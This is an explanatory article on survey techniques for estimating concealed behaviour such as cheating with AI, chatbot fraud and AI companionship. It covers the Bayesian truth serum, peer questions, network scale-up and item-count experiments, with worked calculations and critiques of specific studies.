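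The answer options can also make it easier to admit to something. In one experiment, researchers asked 133 people at a behavioural science conference about 25 questionable research practices. Those who could answer only yes or no admitted to 3.8 practices on average, while those who could choose between "never", "once or twice", "occasionally" and "frequently" admitted to 6.0. Of the admissions on the longer scale, 64% were "once or twice". Apparently some people didn't think doing something once or twice counted as a yes. Someone who has jailbroken a chatbot once might also answer no to a yes-or-no question.

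But the longer scale has three options for admitting something and only one for denying it, so a person clicking at random would admit it three times in four instead of one time in two. Respondents may also read the options as a hint about what is normal. In an experiment that Yan describes, people reported an average of 2.6 sexual partners over five years when the options stopped at "5 and more", and 5.3 when they went up to "100 and more". The options could influence answers about hours spent with an AI companion just as easily.

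### Rewards for the truth

Anonymity and gentle wording make it easier to answer honestly, but they don't give respondents a reason to do so. Paying for truthful answers seems to require already knowing the truth, which would make the survey unnecessary. In 2004, the economist Drazen Prelec published the Bayesian truth serum, a method meant to avoid this problem by scoring each answer against what respondents expected others to say.

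Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, set out the procedure. Each respondent answers a question and then predicts what percentage of the others will give each answer. Researchers calculate the share who actually gave each answer and the average prediction for it (a geometric mean, which multiplies the predictions together and takes a root). The respondent's answer then earns an information score:

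information score = log(actual share giving that answer / average predicted share)

Suppose 10% of respondents say that they have used a chatbot for fraud, and everyone had predicted 5%. Yes was twice as common as expected, so everyone who said yes scores log 2, or 0.69. No was slightly less common than expected, at 90% instead of 95%, so everyone who said no scores −0.05. A second score rewards accurate predictions:

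prediction score = α × the sum, over all answers, of actual share × log(own predicted share / actual share)

The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other, and α sets its weight in the total. The researchers add the two scores and reward people who have high totals.

Honest answers should pay more because people tend to overestimate how many others are like them. Someone who has used a chatbot to commit fraud will usually expect more "yes" answers than the rest of the group does. That person will therefore think "yes" is likely to be more common than predicted, and so likely to pay more.

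The argument assumes that everyone else is telling the truth, which is a strong assumption for a shameful behaviour. If enough people deny the behaviour, the formula rewards denial. Suppose again that 10% have done it, but half of them deny it and the average prediction is 8%. Only 5% say yes, which is less than predicted, so an honest yes scores −0.47 and a false no scores 0.03.

The best-known trial of the truth serum, from 2012, concerned research misconduct. The researchers emailed a survey to 5,964 academic psychologists at major US universities, and 2,155 responded. Every respondent earned a donation to charity. The researchers told one group that more truthful answers, as judged by a method published in the journal *Science*, would increase the donation. The table shows the share who admitted to each of four practices, out of the ten in the survey.

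| Practice | Ordinary survey | With a reward for truth |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting everything a study measured | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The increases in the two middle rows are statistically significant. The near-tripling for falsified data is the most striking result, but it is based on a few dozen admissions at most and could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

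Australian researchers later used the same method to study students who submit work they didn't write. They surveyed 4,098 students and promised half of them a larger donation to their chosen charity for more truthful answers (Curtis, *1 in 10 university students getting away with online cheating*, 2021). In that half, about two and a half times as many students admitted to buying and submitting an assignment. The reward made little difference to how many admitted to using shared or pre-written work, which Curtis said students find more acceptable (Times Higher Education, *Self-confessed cheats ‘the tip of the iceberg’*, 2021).

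The headline estimates from both studies are higher than the admission rates because they also use respondents' guesses about how many of their peers had done each thing and how many of those would admit it. Suppose 2% admit something, and respondents guess that 10% have done it and that one in five of those would admit it. Dividing 2% by one fifth gives a second estimate of 10%. The geometric mean of 2%, 10% and 10% is just under 6%, about three times the admission rate. The same method turned a 1.7% admission rate for falsifying data among psychologists into an estimate of 9%. The Australian estimate that 8% of students had bought assignments combined the same three kinds of figure. If about 2% would have admitted it without a reward, as in earlier surveys, the reward raised admissions to about 5%, and guesses about other students raised the estimate to 8%.

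Neville and Williams then tested the truth serum on 877 Prolific users. A journal had approved their plan before they collected data, so they could not change the analysis to suit the results. Everyone received £1, and in two of the three groups the top-scoring half could earn up to £1 more. The researchers expected these two groups to agree more with socially undesirable statements, but the groups agreed less. Paying half the bonus midway, to show that the money was real, did not help.

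Since no one knew the participants' true attitudes, less agreement could conceivably mean better answers. If the bonus made people read more carefully, for example, fewer would have agreed with shocking statements by accident. Neville and Williams instead conclude that their study, the second of its kind to challenge the method, casts "serious doubt" on the method. Their test concerned attitudes and private bonuses rather than misconduct and charity, so it doesn't directly contradict the Australian result, but it makes that result harder to rely on.

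One problem with the truth serum is that it depends on trust. Researchers usually tell respondents that an algorithm can score their truthfulness, without explaining how. Neville and Williams note that when the method fails, researchers often blame unfamiliarity or disbelief, and that people online may doubt they will be paid a bonus. Understanding the method may not help. The Australian students got a link explaining the scoring, and anyone who followed it could have worked out that the formula compares answers with predictions and can't detect an individual lie. The extra admissions may have come mostly from students who believed the researchers or didn't want to cheat a charity.

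### Trying these remedies on AI use

No published study appears to have used the truth serum to measure AI use. Researchers who study cheating with AI have used item counts instead, as Newton did in the United Kingdom. The Cheat Sheet's *Research*, a newsletter issue on academic cheating, mentions the Australian multiplier of two and a half alongside a nearly threefold gap in an item count on ChatGPT, and concludes that the true extent of AI misconduct is "very probably considerably higher" than surveys show. But the multiplier may not apply to essays written by chatbots. The reward barely changed what students said about shared work, and getting a chatbot to write an essay may be closer to that than to hiring a ghostwriter, because it is cheap, common and easy to excuse. The multiplier would be more plausible for fraud, though nobody has tested it there either.

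Forgiving wording is already in use, but without a blunter version for comparison. Grosse and Ebert used very mild terms to ask about getting round refusals, and a quarter of regular users said they had tried. No one knows how many would have said so if the question had mentioned breaking the provider's rules. A survey firm could find out by giving each version to a random half of its sample. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 8%, however, it would need about 2,500 people in each half, five times as many as Verasight had in each half of its loneliness poll.

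## Asking about peers and friends

People who won't admit to a behaviour may still talk freely about others who do it, so researchers sometimes ask what friends, classmates or colleagues do and use the answers to infer what respondents do themselves. The University of Chicago survey of 338 undergraduates took this approach and found reported AI use of 60% for the students themselves and 90% for their peers. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI Use*, concluded that social desirability bias was a key cause of the gap, and Imas puts the true figure at about 90%.

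### How the Chicago researchers explain the gap

Imas, an economist, described the survey in an interview for Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025). In the winter of 2024–25, the team asked students whether they ever used AI, which systems, and how many days a week. Students then answered the same questions about their peers, with a representative friend in mind. The median answer for peers was four to five days a week, while the largest group of students reported using AI themselves zero to one day a week.

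According to the University of Chicago's summary of the research, the two questions should give estimates of the same number because respondents belong to the same student body as the peers they describe. Students have a reason to lie about their own AI use but little reason to lie about other people's. The gap between the answers therefore "should reflect misreporting induced by social desirability bias", according to a passage from the paper quoted in Scholastic Alchemy's *Education Reads to Start Your Week, June 8th*.

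Imas also sees peer questions as more widely useful than techniques that use chance to hide each answer, which do little to protect self-image. Bursztyn and colleagues likewise suggest that third-person wording might address that problem.

The researchers showed the two percentages to a separate group of undergraduates (98 of them, according to The Hechinger Report) and asked them to explain the difference in their own words. Most pointed to shame and to worries about seeming incompetent. Some wrote that admitting to AI use was like admitting that you were "lazy" or couldn't do coursework on your own, and one mentioned the fear of expulsion. But another thought that a small group of students relied on AI for coursework and that the rest had wrongly concluded that most people did.

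These explanations make it plausible that shame caused some of the gap, but they can't show how much. The second group knew no more about their classmates' habits than the first. A student who already believed that 90% of students used AI would naturally conclude that many of those who said no were lying, and that explanation would be wrong if the belief was wrong.

### Why honest students could produce the same gap

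The question's wording may be part of the problem. According to The Hechinger Report, 90% of the students believed that "the average student on campus" used AI. If 60% of students use AI, the average student does use it, in the ordinary sense of the phrase, and all 338 respondents could truthfully have said so. The 90% would then be the share of students who think AI use is common, not an estimate of how common it is. A true prevalence of 55% could produce that result as easily as one of 95%.

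The answers about days per week avoid this problem, but they are hard to compare. The 40% who said they didn't use AI all belong in the zero-to-one-day group, which could easily be the largest even if most users opened a chatbot every day. Also, the figure for peers is a median, while the figure for the students themselves is the most common answer.

Researchers can fix the wording by asking for a number. *Peer substance use overestimation among French university students* asked second-year students to estimate how many out of 10 students in their field and on their campus smoked, drank or used cannabis. Asked this way about AI, a Chicago student who knew that 60% of the campus used it would have answered six.

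Even a well-worded question about peers works only if people know what their peers do, and research on drinking suggests they often don't. In 1963, Bruun and Hauge reported that young men in the Nordic countries tended to believe others their age drank more than they did (recounted in *Young people's overestimation of peer substance use*). Perkins, Haines and Rice (2005), in *Misperceiving the College Drinking Norm and Related Problems*, found the same pattern across the United States. More than 70% of the 76,000 students in their study overestimated how much their peers drank, according to HealthDay's *College Students Overestimate Peers' Drinking* (2005). At colleges where not drinking was the norm, only 21% of students realised that the typical student didn't drink.

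The size of the error is in dispute. *Students overestimate alcohol abuse*, from Hobart and William Smith Colleges, cites a 2000 study by Henry Wechsler of Harvard, which found that only 29% of students overestimated binge drinking on their campus. Much of this research is also circular. Researchers who study drinking usually trust what students say about themselves and conclude that they misjudge their peers, while Ling and colleagues trust the reports about peers and conclude that students lie about themselves. If students understate their own drinking, some of the well-known overestimation isn't real.

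*Socializing social sampling models* helps separate the two explanations. It followed about 100 first-year psychology students, who began the year believing that their peers drank more and studied less than those peers reported. Students could produce this pattern by giving flattering answers about themselves. Later in the year, though, they believed that their peers studied more than those peers reported. Exaggerating their own studying would have had the opposite effect, so by then at least some students were probably misjudging their peers.

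The University of Michigan's *Results of the Fall 2025 U-M Undergraduate Student GenAI Sentiment Survey* reports a larger gap than Chicago's. The survey drew 1,611 responses through instructors who volunteered to share it. Only 20% of students said they usually or always used AI, while 74% believed their peers used it that often. Ambiguity about the "average student" can't explain this gap, because if only 20% were frequent users, the average student wasn't one.

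If 74% were the true share, nearly three quarters of frequent users would have understated their use. That is a lot of concealment for a sample in which 871 students said they used AI to summarise material, though students may find it easier to admit to using AI than to using it constantly. Similarly, about 22% of students admitted to following AI policies only sometimes or less, while 80% thought this described their peers. The university calls students' misjudgment of their peers and social desirability "equally possible" explanations.

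Both can operate at once, and simple arithmetic shows why the Chicago data can't separate them. Let π, f and g again be the true prevalence, the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate, and let m be the amount by which students overestimate their peers. Then

peer estimate − self-report = πf − (1 − π)g + m

The survey measures only the left-hand side of the equation, so every row of the table fits the results equally well. The table treats Chicago's 90% as a real estimate of the share of students who use AI, and assumes that no non-user claimed to use it.

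| True share using AI | Overestimate of peers | Users who denied it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 points | 0% |
| 70% | 20 points | 14% |
| 80% | 10 points | 25% |
| 90% | 0 points | 33% |

### Projection and the missing comparison

Some researchers defend peer questions for another reason. The American Marketing Association explains that people project their own behaviour and beliefs onto others, so an answer about "most people" partly reveals the respondent's own. On this view, respondents don't need to know much about their peers. At least three quarters of the Chicago students who said they didn't use AI must have said that the average student did. These students were hiding their own use if they were projecting, but they may have been honest non-users if they were describing what they saw around them.

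The idea comes from consumer research. *Social Desirability Bias and the Validity of Indirect Questioning* (Fisher, 1993) reports three studies comparing questions about oneself with questions about other people. Asking about other people changed the average answers on socially sensitive matters but made no significant difference on neutral ones, as one would expect if the method removed embarrassment and did little else. This is decent evidence, although the studies did not compare the answers with the truth.

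The Chicago study lacked a neutral comparison of this kind. The researchers could have asked the same pair of questions about something nobody hides, such as using the library's website. A 30-point gap there would have suggested that students misjudge each other even without shame. The check would still have been imperfect, because students may misjudge AI use more than library use. Chatbots are easy to notice, and Imas bases his figure of 90% partly on having seen ChatGPT open on laptops all over his classroom. Students see the same screens, which could lead them to overestimate how many of their peers use AI. Students who leave ChatGPT open where a professor can see it also don't seem to be trying hard to hide their use.

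Imas suggests another test of the theory, in a workplace that encourages AI, where people would be ashamed of not using it. If shame causes the gap, the gap should reverse there, whereas misjudgement caused by visible screens would leave its direction unchanged. That makes the workplace a better test than a second campus where students are ashamed of using AI.

People's answers about themselves can differ from their answers about others for reasons other than underreporting. Faunalytics' *Direct Versus Indirect Questioning* describes a US survey in which 15.6% of people said that low meat prices mattered more to them than the animals' well-being, but 67.5% said that the average American felt that way. Faunalytics attributes the difference to social desirability bias. That may be right, but the difference could also arise because many people sincerely believe that they are kinder than average.

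### Students who openly admit to using AI

British students don't seem to need an indirect question. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank. In December 2025, 95% said they had used AI in at least one way that academic year. If those answers were truthful, at most 5% of respondents could have been hiding their use.

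The question listed uses of AI with examples that included Grammarly, Google Translate and automatic captions on YouTube, so a student who had never opened a chatbot could easily have ticked one. Only 56% said they used AI to generate text with tools such as ChatGPT, down from 64% a year earlier. Chicago's 60% falls between those two figures, so some of the difference between the surveys may come from what students count as "using AI".

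But the answers to a second HEPI question weaken that explanation. HEPI defined generative AI as tools that produce text, images and other content in response to prompts, and asked students what they had ever used it for when preparing assessed work. In response, 94% reported at least one use, up from 89% the year before and just over half in the first survey. They did so even though the risk of being accused of cheating was among the reasons students gave most often for avoiding AI. The list of specific and mostly innocent tasks, such as asking for an explanation of a concept, probably helped them remember using AI and made it easier to admit.

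HEPI's figure for any use of AI rose from 66% in 2024 to 92% in 2025, so a gap of a few months between two surveys can also look like a difference in honesty. But comparable American students were already reporting high use when the Chicago team did its research. *Generative AI in Higher Education*, a 2025 paper on Middlebury College, reports that over 80% of students said they used AI for academic work in a survey from December 2024 to February 2025. At Harvard, 87.5% of 326 undergraduates said they used generative AI in a spring 2024 survey reported by The Decoder.

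These results support Imas's guess that true use at Chicago was well above 60%. They fit his explanation less well, because students at Middlebury and Harvard openly reported using AI. Perhaps Chicago's campus was more hostile to AI. The Chicago survey's short, general question may also have missed people who would have reported use if shown a list of specific uses, or its sample may have been unusual.

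Imas expected the shame to fade, as it did with calculators. By spring 2026, 84% of students at one American university told Henricksen and Gallagher (2026) that they used generative AI at least weekly. Shame about using AI at all may now be too weak to distort a student survey much.

Students may still be ashamed of particular uses. Only 12% of the HEPI sample said they had put AI-generated text directly into assessed work, and only 15% considered that acceptable. Similarly, 15% said they used AI for friendship, company, advice or tackling loneliness. Unlike the 95%, these figures are low enough that many more students could have used AI in these ways and denied it. A student who readily admits that ChatGPT explained a concept to her may still lie about using it to write an essay.

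### Asking about one close friend

A stricter design asks respondents about their closest friend instead of the average student. Each respondent says whether that friend, who is not named, has done the behaviour. The share who say yes estimates the prevalence among close friends. Since each answer concerns one person, respondents can't all say yes merely because the behaviour is common. They also know more about a close friend than they can learn about other students from seeing screens in a lecture hall. Researchers have used such questions to study abortion in countries where it is illegal.

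The method replaces one kind of false negative with another. In a direct survey, researchers miss users who deny what they did. Here they miss users whose friends don't know. Suppose that 5% of people depend emotionally on a chatbot, that their closest friends know about it in 40% of cases, and that 1% of everyone else is wrongly suspected of it. The friend question gives

0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 2.95%

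If half of the dependent users denied their dependence when asked directly, and the rate of false positives were the same, the direct question would give an estimate of 3.45%. The friend question's estimate would be further from the truth, even though nobody lied in answering it.

The method helps only when people are more open with their friends than with a survey. For AI companions, the opposite seems at least as likely, given how many users hide them from their partners. Even people who live together can be unaware of each other's chatbot use. In a poll described in *Survey shows parents underestimate their teenagers’ use of AI chatbots*, only 51% of parents said that their child used chatbots, fewer than the teenagers' own answers implied, and over a quarter were unsure. Parents would presumably know even less about a chatbot romance, which teenagers have more reason to hide than homework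 help.

Close friends are also an unrepresentative sample of the population. Several respondents may think of the same popular person, while someone with no close friends may be left out entirely. That is a serious flaw in a survey of emotional dependence, because people who turn to a chatbot out of loneliness are among the most important to count.

Friends also tend to resemble each other. In *Alcohol drinking among college students*, students' drinking correlated more strongly with their friends' drinking than with that of students overall, though the correlation with friends was only about 0.36. If heavy chatbot users refuse a survey, their friends may be underrepresented too, and asking about friends would recover only some of the missing users.

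### Counting acquaintances

The network scale-up method extends the question from one friend to everyone a respondent knows. The anthropologist H. Russell Bernard and colleagues developed it after the 1985 Mexico City earthquake, when they wanted to estimate how many people had died. Respondents say how many people they know with some trait, and researchers divide the total by the number of people they know altogether:

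estimated prevalence = known acquaintances with the trait / all acquaintances

Few people can say how many acquaintances they have, so researchers estimate it from groups of known size. Suppose nurses make up 0.5% of a country's population and a respondent knows two of them. Her network then contains about 2 / 0.005, or 400 people. Researchers combine many such groups, because one respondent might work in a hospital and another might never meet a nurse.

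Suppose four respondents have networks of 150, 250, 200 and 400 people, and know one, three, zero and six people who have a romantic relationship with a chatbot. Together they know 10 such people among 1,000 acquaintances, so the estimate is 1%.

Asking respondents about people they know captures more cases of rare behaviour than asking about their own, and it doesn't require them to admit to anything. If 0.15% of people do something, a direct survey of 1,000 people will include one or two of them. If each respondent knows 300 people, the same survey covers 300,000 acquaintances, of whom about 450 do it. Many respondents will know the same people, so this is less information than 450 separate cases would provide, but still far more than one or two.

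The calculation fails when people keep their chatbot romances secret. Suppose that 4% of people have a chatbot romance and that each has told a quarter of their acquaintances. The four respondents would know 40 such people but know about only 10 of the romances, so the estimate would again be 1%. It would also be 1% if 10% of people had a chatbot romance and each had told one acquaintance in ten, because the respondents would still know about only 10 cases.

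Researchers can correct for this if they know what share of a user's acquaintances are aware of the behaviour. If a quarter are aware, they would multiply the estimate by four. To learn that share, they have to find users and ask whom they have told, as Matthew Salganik and colleagues did with heavy drug users in Curitiba, Brazil. For chatbot romance, the obvious place to recruit would be an online fan group, whose members have already told somebody. People who have told nobody are the hardest to find, so the sample would overstate the share and the correction would be too small.

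People often hide even ordinary AI use from acquaintances. A respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* said, "I don't tend to tell people I use AI for my emails", and others would tell colleagues but not clients. Students in *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of Students' AI Use Concealment Intention* (2026) rated statements such as "I intend to keep my use of AI tools private." Such concealment is now common enough that researchers study it directly, as Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) do in *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)*. A scale-up survey would need a separate correction for each use, since someone may be open about using AI for emails but keep an AI girlfriend secret.

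False suspicion has the opposite effect and inflates the estimate. If the true prevalence is 0.15% and each respondent has 300 acquaintances and wrongly counts one of them, the error adds 0.33 percentage points, making the estimate more than three times too high even with no secrecy. A respondent could wrongly suspect an acquaintance of fraud after receiving one unusually polished email.

### What elections can and can't prove

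The best evidence that people can report accurately on those around them comes from elections, where their reports can be checked against the official count. In *Asking about social circles improves election predictions*, Galesic and colleagues (2018) asked people how they intended to vote and how their social contacts would vote. In both the 2016 US and 2017 French presidential elections, the answers about contacts predicted the results better than people's own intentions did.

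This success may have had little to do with shame. Each respondent provides information about a whole social circle, including people who never answer polls. Respondents also report on their own contacts, whom they know far better than they know the average citizen. Peer questions could similarly help AI surveys by covering users who don't take part.

But people talk about politics, and supporters of a candidate often want their friends to know, so elections are a favourable case. Evidence from elections is a good reason to ask students what share of their friends use ChatGPT for coursework, but a much weaker one to ask how many of their friends are in love with it. To test whether people can answer the second question, researchers could recruit pairs of friends, ask each about the other, and compare the answers with chat histories that both agreed to share.

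## Item counts and what they found about AI cheating

In an item count, or list experiment, researchers show respondents a list of statements and ask how many are true of them, but not which ones, so that each person's answer stays hidden. Respondents report on themselves, so the method doesn't depend on what their friends know. Researchers have used it to estimate how many university students cheat with AI in Vietnam, the United Kingdom and the United States.

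### How a count hides an answer

Suppose a survey firm wants to know how many adults have had a romantic conversation with a chatbot. It splits its sample at random into two groups and shows one of them a short list:

- I have a pet.
- I have been on a plane in the past year.
- I speak three or more languages.
- I have read a novel in the past month.

The other group sees a long list, with the same four statements plus "I have had a romantic conversation with an AI chatbot." A woman in that group answers "3" if she has a pet, has just read a novel and has had such a conversation. The firm can't tell which three statements she meant.

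It can still estimate the total. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so pets and novels should add the same amount to both averages. Any difference should come from the extra statement:

estimated prevalence = average count on the long list − average count on the short list

If the averages are 1.78 and 1.70, the estimate is 0.08, or 8%.

The price of this privacy is noise. Each count also reflects pets, flights and novels, and by chance one group will have more of these than the other. The standard error is

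standard error = √(s²/n for the long list + s²/n for the short list)

where s is the standard deviation of the counts in a group (roughly how far they typically lie from the group's average) and n is the number of people in it. With 460 people in each group and standard deviations of about 1, the standard error is 6.6 percentage points. If the firm put a direct question to the same 920 people and 8% said yes, it would be less than one point.

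The method also assumes that the extra statement doesn't change how people answer the harmless ones, and that people count truthfully. Both assumptions fail if someone reads the statement about chatbots, wants to avoid any association with the list, and answers "0" despite owning a pet.

Researchers can partly check this by comparing how often people give each answer. Someone who has had a chatbot romance and agrees with one harmless statement should answer "2" on the long list instead of "1". The extra statement can therefore move people up but never down, and for any number y:

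share who did it and agree with exactly y harmless statements = share answering y or fewer on the short list − share answering y or fewer on the long list

A result well below zero means that some people did not count truthfully. A positive result doesn't show that everyone did, because people who leave out only the sensitive statement lower the estimate without making any part of it negative.

Some truthful counts reveal how a respondent answered the sensitive statement. Someone who answers "5" on the long list admits to every statement, including the sensitive one, so a person whose true count is 5 may say "4" instead. Answering "0" means rejecting every statement, which is safe when the sensitive one is about a chatbot romance. It isn't safe when an employer that promotes AI asks about using it, because "0" identifies the people who don't. To make both answers rare, researchers can include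 one statement that almost everyone accepts and one that almost everyone rejects. Adding more statements also protects respondents better, but usually makes the counts more variable and the estimate noisier.

A double list gets more information from the same sample. The firm writes two sets of harmless statements, A and B, and everyone reports how many in each set are true of them. Half the sample sees the chatbot statement added to A, and the other half sees it added to B. Each list yields an estimate, and the firm averages the two. If people's counts on A and B are unrelated, this cuts the standard error by about 30%, from 6.6 points to 4.7. The error falls further if people with high counts on one list also have high counts on the other, since the firm is then partly comparing people with themselves. The two estimates should also roughly agree, so a large difference would suggest a problem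 with one of the lists. But everyone sees two similar lists, only one of which contains something startling, and some may guess why.

### Two studies that asked both ways

An item count measures underreporting only if researchers also ask the question directly. Two studies of cheating with AI did so.

Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, surveyed 1,386 undergraduates at Thai Nguyen University in Vietnam in May 2023, about six months after the launch of ChatGPT. They divided the students at random into three groups. The first group saw only four harmless statements, which were about serving on the class management board, getting a top mark in any subject, planning to take summer courses, and planning to take a master's degree. The second group also saw a statement about having cheated in assignments or tests with ChatGPT, and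 the third saw the same four statements plus one about intending to. The researchers then asked the first group directly whether they had cheated this way and whether they intended to. They asked only this group because the other students had already read a statement about cheating.

Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, adapted the method for UK undergraduates in their second year or above. He recruited them through Prolific in August 2024 and asked about the previous 12 months, which covered the 2023/24 academic year. The main comparison was between 616 students who were given a short list and 640 who were given a long one.

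| Statement | Item count (standard error) | Direct question | Gap in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had cheated using ChatGPT, Vietnam | 23.7% (6.8) | 9.6% | 14.0 (7.0) |
| Intended to cheat using ChatGPT, Vietnam | 21.6% (6.9) | 22.5% | −0.9 (7.2) |
| Had used AI tools to cheat in the past 12 months, UK | 21.9% (6.5) | 8.9% | 13.0 (6.6) |

The item count estimate for past cheating is about two and a half times the direct figure, though Nguyen and Goto describe it as almost three times. The ratio is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.3 to about 28 percentage points, so the item count estimate could be barely higher than the direct figure or almost four times as high.

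The result also weakens when the researchers adjust for students' characteristics and school. For example, students in later years agreed with more of the harmless statements, and the group that saw the statement about past cheating happened to include slightly more of these students. That imbalance alone added about a percentage point to the estimate. With all the adjustments, the item-count estimate falls to 20.4%, with a standard error of 6.6 points, and the gap shrinks to about 11 points, which is no longer statistically significant at the 95% level.

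Newton's gap is also only just significant, with a margin of error from 0.2 to 26 points. But two independent studies in different countries found almost the same gap, which is stronger evidence than either study alone. An average weighted toward the more precise study gives a gap of 13.5 points, with a margin of error from about 4 to 23. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the size of any correction remains very uncertain.

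Neither study can support much detail about who cheats. Nguyen and Goto split their sample by sex and year of study, and the estimate for women in their first two years was −10%. A negative share is impossible, but such an estimate isn't surprising with a standard error of 12.7 points. They treat it as showing no evidence of cheating in this group and report that cheating was 43 points more common among women in later years. About 10 of those points come from the negative estimate. They recommend stricter management of female students in their final years, but such a noisy comparison is weak support for that.

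### Why admit an intention but not an act

In the Vietnamese survey, students seemed to hide past cheating but not plans to cheat. Fear of punishment could explain this, since cheating broke the schools' rules but planning to cheat did not. The schools reminded students of the rules every semester. A first offence meant failing the subject, and repeated offences could mean expulsion. The survey invitations also came from the schools, through their internal systems.

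A student may also find it easier to think of herself as honest when she says she might cheat than when she admits she already has, because she can still change her mind.

A simpler possibility is that the students answered the direct questions truthfully. ChatGPT was new, and some students may not have had an occasion to cheat with it yet. The students who were asked directly answered both questions, so at least 13% must have said that they intended to cheat but had not done so. If they were telling the truth, past cheating was much rarer than the intention to cheat, and the item count for past cheating came out too high by chance.

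The data fit either account. The gap between the methods was about 15 points larger for past cheating than for intentions, with a standard error of 7 to 8 points. If students were equally frank about both, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. The agreement on intentions also doesn't prove that students answered that question honestly. Its standard error was 7.2 points, so about one in eight students could have hidden an intention to cheat without the comparison detecting it.

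### What Newton changed

Newton used six harmless statements unrelated to AI, such as "I wear glasses or contact lenses for reading." A student who agreed with everything on the long list would have had to answer "7", revealing that they agreed with the sensitive statement too. Newton therefore merged the two extreme answers into one option, "0 or 7", so that students who agreed with every statement gave the same answer as those who agreed with none.

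As a result, he couldn't tell which of the two a student meant, so he counted all these answers as zero. Each student who meant seven would lower the estimate by about 1.1 points. Probably very few did, because only one student in the short-list group agreed with all six statements, while 34 agreed with none. Because of the change, the two groups saw different answer options, so the comparison also assumes that an odd-looking option didn't put anyone off.

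In a pilot with about 100 students in each group, Newton included an attention check. It listed nonsensical statements and one true one, "I am a living human being", and asked how many were true. The right answer was "1", but many participants answered "5", apparently because the true statement was fifth on the list. One wrote to apologise after realising the mistake. For the main study, Newton labelled the statements with letters and added an example.

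Such mistakes matter because they may not cancel out between the groups. Suppose that 10% of people ignore the instructions and enter the position of a random statement. They average 3.5 with six statements and 4 with seven, which adds five percentage points to the estimated prevalence. The same people might have no trouble with a yes-or-no question. Confusion could then explain part of a gap between an item count and a direct question, but it would look the same as dishonesty on the direct question.

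The two groups may not have been fully comparable either. Newton opened the surveys in turn, recruiting about 100 students at a time, rather than assigning students at random. This was meant to stop people from taking both. Batches usually filled within hours, and the groups look similar on age, sex and subject. But students who respond first to an invitation may differ from those who respond later, and if the share who wear glasses differed by a few percentage points between the groups, the estimate of cheating would shift by the same amount.

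The most important difference between Newton's two questions may be their wording. Students who answered directly could say yes, no, or "I used them, but I don't know if it was cheating." Of these students, 8.9% said yes and 9.4% chose the last option. The item count had no such option, so unsure students had to decide whether the statement about cheating was true for them. If they all decided it was, the comparable direct figure is 18.3%, and the gap shrinks from 13 points to under four, well within the margin of error. If none did, the gap remains 13 points. Without knowing how they decided, no one can say how much of the gap came from concealment.

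Newton also asked the short-list group to describe what they had done, and their answers showed little agreement on what counts as cheating. One student used ChatGPT to turn research notes into a first draft and called it cheating. Another asked it questions when stuck and also considered that cheating. A third had it write an essay plan and allocate the time left before the deadline, and said this was not cheating. Yet 85% of the whole sample agreed that they knew their university's rules on AI.

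Newton multiplies the item-count estimate by the number of students in the country to suggest that almost 650,000 may have cheated. That figure includes first-years and postgraduates, whom he did not survey. For the 1.1 million undergraduates his sample was meant to represent, the margin of error alone gives a range of about 100,000 to 380,000 cheaters.

### A large American study without a direct question

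Igor Chirikov of UC Berkeley and his colleagues published a much larger item count in *Science* in May 2026, using spring 2024 data from more than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities. Chirikov told Maya Kapoor in an interview for UC Berkeley that at least 9% of students who used AI had cheated with it. The share was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users. About two thirds of all students used AI, so the 9% is equivalent to about 6% of all students.

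These figures are well below Newton's item count of 26.4% for students who used AI, and 9% is outside its margin of error. But the American statement appears to have been narrower. A consortium of universities ran the survey, and the University of Pittsburgh's *Artificial Intelligence Preliminary Report* (2025) prints the short list its students received. UCLA used the same short list that spring and also published the long one, which added a statement about handing in AI-generated material as one's own work while "knowing it may not be allowed." A student who asked ChatGPT for an essay plan could count that as cheating in Newton's survey but could hardly agree with UCLA's statement.

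UCLA also published how many students gave each answer, so the assumptions can be tested. The average answer was 1.43 among the 1,487 students with the short list and 1.39 among the 1,431 with the long one, which gives an estimated prevalence of −3.4%, with a standard error of 3.0 percentage points. Chance could push the estimate slightly below zero if the true figure is small. But 14% of students with the long list answered "0", compared with only 8% of those with the short list. Adding a statement can't make fewer statements true, and a difference that large would almost never arise by chance.

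The table shows the results of the check described earlier for the UCLA answers and the Vietnam answers about past cheating. Each row gives the implied share of all students who had both cheated and agreed with the row's number of harmless statements.

| Harmless statements agreed with | Cheated, Vietnam | Cheated, UCLA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | −5.6% |
| 1 | 7.9% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 9.8% | −0.7% |
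| 3 | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 2.1% | (only three on the list) |
| Total | 23.7% | −3.4% |

The Vietnamese answers pass this test, and Nguyen and Goto, who ran a formal version of it, found no sign that the extra statement had changed the other answers. The 2.1% who agreed with all four harmless statements were ten students who answered "5" and so admitted to cheating. They may not have minded admitting it, or they may have picked the highest number without reading.

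The UCLA answers fail the test in the first row. At least one student in twenty with the long list seems to have answered "0" when something on it was true. Part of the reason may be that all three statements on the short list are about AI. They concern assigned readings on AI ethics, hearing classmates mention using AI for assignments, and often explaining to classmates how to use it. Having taught classmates to use ChatGPT may look less harmless when listed with a statement about cheating, and a nervous student could have denied everything. Newton's statements about glasses and favourite seasons avoid that risk but make the cheating statement stand out more.

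It isn't clear whether UCLA's students were among Chirikov's 95,000, but the same lists could have had the same effect elsewhere. If students across the country also answered "0" untruthfully, the national estimate is too low. If daily and monthly users did so at different rates, the comparison between them would also be unreliable. The large sample doesn't reduce any bias from untruthful answers, though it shrinks the standard error for all AI users to less than a percentage point, assuming that they all received one of the lists and that their answers varied about as much as those at UCLA.

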